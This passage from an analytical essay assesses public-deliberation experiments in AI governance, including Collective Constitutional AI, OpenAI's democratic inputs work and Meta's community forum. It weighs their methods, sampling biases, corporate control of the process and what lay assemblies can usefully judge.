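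| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Discussed proposals in small groups | Opinions before and after, and knowledge | Used the findings as advice |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | None | Preferences between answers | Adopted some changes |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | None | Hopes, experiences and fears | Used the findings as advice |

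The public constitution is the only one of these that provides much evidence about the quality of a decision. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project created it. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and demands that a constitution couldn't implement, such as that the AI should report crimes.

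The researchers then divided the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95% of A but only 40% of B like a statement. The statement would win an ordinary vote with 77%, but its score is only 0.38. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. This filter is much stricter than a majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. It keeps out principles that a minority dislikes, but also protections that only the minority wants.

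The filter also limits what cognitive diversity can contribute. One person's unusual idea could get into the constitution only if nearly everyone who voted on it saw its value at once, because participants had no opportunity to argue for it.

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues compared the two models on several tests:

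- The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.
- The two models did equally well on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).
- Human raters found them about equally helpful. They rated the models slightly differently on harm, but the paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.
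- The public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it refused to answer more often.

The models also handled some controversial questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists believe it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

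Landemore cites the bias results as evidence that public input can make a model better. The results support that claim but give little evidence about why the model improved. There was only one public constitution, and an employee might have achieved the same improvement by adding a few principles about impartiality and disability to Anthropic's own list. A test of cognitive diversity would compare constitutions written by varied groups with constitutions written by groups of the same size whose members think alike. Huang and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could at least check how many of the successful ideas came from a random sample of 100 participants.

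It is also uncertain how closely the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow specific principles. The participants also didn't decide what should happen when two principles conflict, so those choices were left to the model. For example, most people want a chatbot to be both honest and kind, but it is harder to decide what it should say when it can't be both.

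OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the work of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams tried methods such as video discussions, votes that record how strongly people feel, and chatbots that ask about values. One team produced guidelines for American participants that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. But many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a guideline with broad support at the time of a vote can have less a month later. These projects tested ways of finding agreement, which does not guarantee that a rule is good.

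In a follow-up, OpenAI asked people to rank four possible answers to each of several sensitive questions. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants' rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the company's existing rules. This shows that participants mostly liked the existing rules, but it doesn't show that the rules were good. OpenAI's researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers adopted some and postponed or rejected others. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

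Meta's forum came closest to Landemore's second tier. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend in which people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met in small groups to discuss 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should seem human. Software moderated the discussions and encouraged quiet members to speak, and experts answered the groups' questions. Another 1,108 people completed the surveys without taking part in the discussions.

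After the forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was 4 to 9 percentage points higher in each country. The opinions of people who had used chatbots and those who hadn't also moved closer together. This suggests discussion can change minds, but greater optimism is an improvement only if people were too pessimistic before. The forum also tested participants' knowledge, which is closer to a measure of quality, although people can learn a lot about chatbots and still choose a poor rule.

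Chang and colleagues' claim that the results apply to the four countries' general populations is doubtful, because only about a third of the people in the first survey were interested in the forum, and only 39% of those invited took part. The researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't fully correct for the bias, because people willing to spend a weekend discussing AI may see it differently from those who wouldn't. The comparison group doesn't solve the problem, since it also consisted of people who had expressed interest.

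Meta says it uses its forums to "inform product and policy decisions". Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes another forum, held in October 2024, on how AI agents should interact with people and offer them personalised help.

### Users, models and owners

Landemore concedes that chatbot users don't represent humanity. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* shows how unbalanced a consultation of chatbot users can be. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by Claude, and people in 159 countries accepted. Nearly half of them lived in North America or Western Europe. Only about 2.5% lived in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15% of the world's population. Anthropic also says its users are probably early adopters who are more enthusiastic about new technology.

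A consultation through chatbots leaves out people who don't use AI, but how much this matters depends on the question. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 70% of people who don't use AI worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. The heaviest users were also much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, almost the same as the 71% among all Americans. A chatbot consultation might therefore measure support for regulation quite well but underestimate support for a slowdown.

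Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without starting again. That is a fair reason to begin with an imperfect process, but such corrections can take a long time. American women had no nationwide right to vote until 1920, more than 130 years after the US constitution took effect. If AI develops as quickly as Landemore fears, there may be no time for the second and third tiers, and the first draft would then matter most because nobody could correct it.

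Landemore also worries about the models that would summarise people's answers. The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models often had more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. She therefore suggests that several models debate the draft, to leave a record of their disagreements, and that people check the draft in the later tiers.

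A debate between models will reveal only what they disagree about. Kohli found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent voters on a language task. If models also share a moral bias, they may all leave out the same concern, which then won't appear in the record of their debate. People from different countries could provide a better check by reading a random sample of the original answers and listing the main concerns before they see the models' summary. Participants in the second tier could also write down their own concerns before they read the draft.

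The companies' control over the process is harder to deal with. A company that runs a consultation chooses the questions, the model that summarises the answers and what to do about the result. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, while 43% trusted independent experts. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly and make sure that the companies don't own the process. But the UN would come in at the end, when the companies might already have chosen the questions.

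### Does any power change hands?

Some critics think that public deliberation about AI avoids the main political questions. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell summarises an argument he developed with Hahrie Han that people who want to democratise AI mostly imagine a small, representative group having a polite discussion. In real democracies, they argue, organised groups struggle over power and money, and the most one can hope for is that the struggle stays peaceful and produces some good policies.

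Farrell's main example is OpenAI's call for proposals for Democratic Inputs. OpenAI asked how a chatbot should treat public figures or disputed opinions, questions that AI companies find troublesome anyway, but not who should decide when to release a new model or who should get the profits. It also said that the experiments were not intended to be binding, at least for now.

Farrell draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin to argue that a deliberating group represents the public by resembling it, as a map represents a country. The group can give accurate information about the public, but it has no authority to act for it. The public hasn't authorised the group's members to decide and can't hold them to account afterwards, because the group breaks up when its work is done. A company can use the conclusions it finds convenient and ignore the rest. Farrell doesn't think this is all hypocrisy,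 and says that many people in the field are sincere and have to fight for resources within their companies.

The pilots support much of this. They were mainly about how chatbots should behave, but when Anthropic asked Americans what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most popular answers were to hold companies legally liable for harm (47%) and to put safety before growth (44%), neither of which a list of principles for a chatbot can do. According to Landemore, a small internal team again wrote Anthropic's new constitution of January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

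Landemore accepts part of the criticism. In her Leiden lecture, she warned of "participation-washing", in which institutions use citizens' panels to make themselves look better without giving up any power. She ranked polls like Meta's among the least powerful forms of deliberation. Most citizens' assemblies can only advise, but in the German-speaking part of Belgium, a council of 24 citizens can put questions on the elected parliament's agenda and convene up to three assemblies a year. Landemore's plan for AI goes further than the pilots because it would cover who should govern the technology, but its result would still not be binding.

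Farrell's alternative relies on organised groups, which can keep up pressure for years, but not everyone affected by AI belongs to one. A union may fight for translators who lose work to AI, while people who depend on a chatbot for company may have no organisation to represent them. An assembly chosen by lottery can include some of these people, so it makes sense to use both approaches. The assembly could identify what people want, and unions, parties and campaign groups could then press companies and governments to do it.

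A company could also give an assembly some power without letting it run the business, by committing in advance to answer every recommendation publicly by a fixed date and explain each refusal. It could go further and let the assembly delay a product until the company has answered. For a law on liability, the assembly should make its recommendations to parliament, since no company can be trusted to decide how much it should pay for its own mistakes.

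### What lay members can judge

Ordinary people are well placed to judge how AI should treat them. They can say whether a chatbot should remember private conversations, pretend to have feelings or refuse to discuss an offensive subject. People with disabilities may also notice obstacles that the designers overlooked. A short briefing can explain what the technology does, and participants know at least as well as any expert what they would find intrusive.

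Participants in a public deliberation can't judge from a briefing whether a safeguard will stop someone from making a poison. That takes testing, and a thousand people with no testing experience will not replace one good tester.

Individual examples also don't show some of a rule's effects. OpenAI's participants looked at one conversation at a time, so they could judge whether a political answer seemed fair, but not whether the same rule would let someone manipulate millions of voters. OpenAI gave this as one reason for not simply adopting participants' preferences. The reason is sound, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep the final decision. If an assembly received independent estimates of the wider effects, it could take them into account, and the company would have less reason to overrule it.

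Lay members can also decide how much risk is acceptable, provided that experts estimate the risk separately. Suppose experts put a model's chance of causing a serious accident between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. An assembly can decide whether the company should act on the more pessimistic figure, what benefits would justify the risk and who should compensate the victims, even though it can't narrow the range. An assembly takes months, so it should set these rules in advance and let an expert panel apply them to each release.

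The quality of these judgments depends heavily on the briefing. If every member reads the same document and it omits a danger its writers overlooked, an assembly of 1,000 may be no wiser than one of ten. Meta's forum had an advisory committee check its materials, but this helps only if the committee can notice what the writers missed. A safer approach would be to have two teams with different views write separate briefings, give each briefing to half the assembly, and then let the halves question each other. Members should also be able to call experts whom the organisers didn't choose.

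Researchers could test whether lay members notice things that experts miss. They could give several assemblies and several expert panels the information available before a past AI incident that the participants hadn't heard of, and ask each group what might go wrong. If the assemblies identified real problems that the panels overlooked, without raising too many false alarms, that would be direct evidence for Landemore's second reason.
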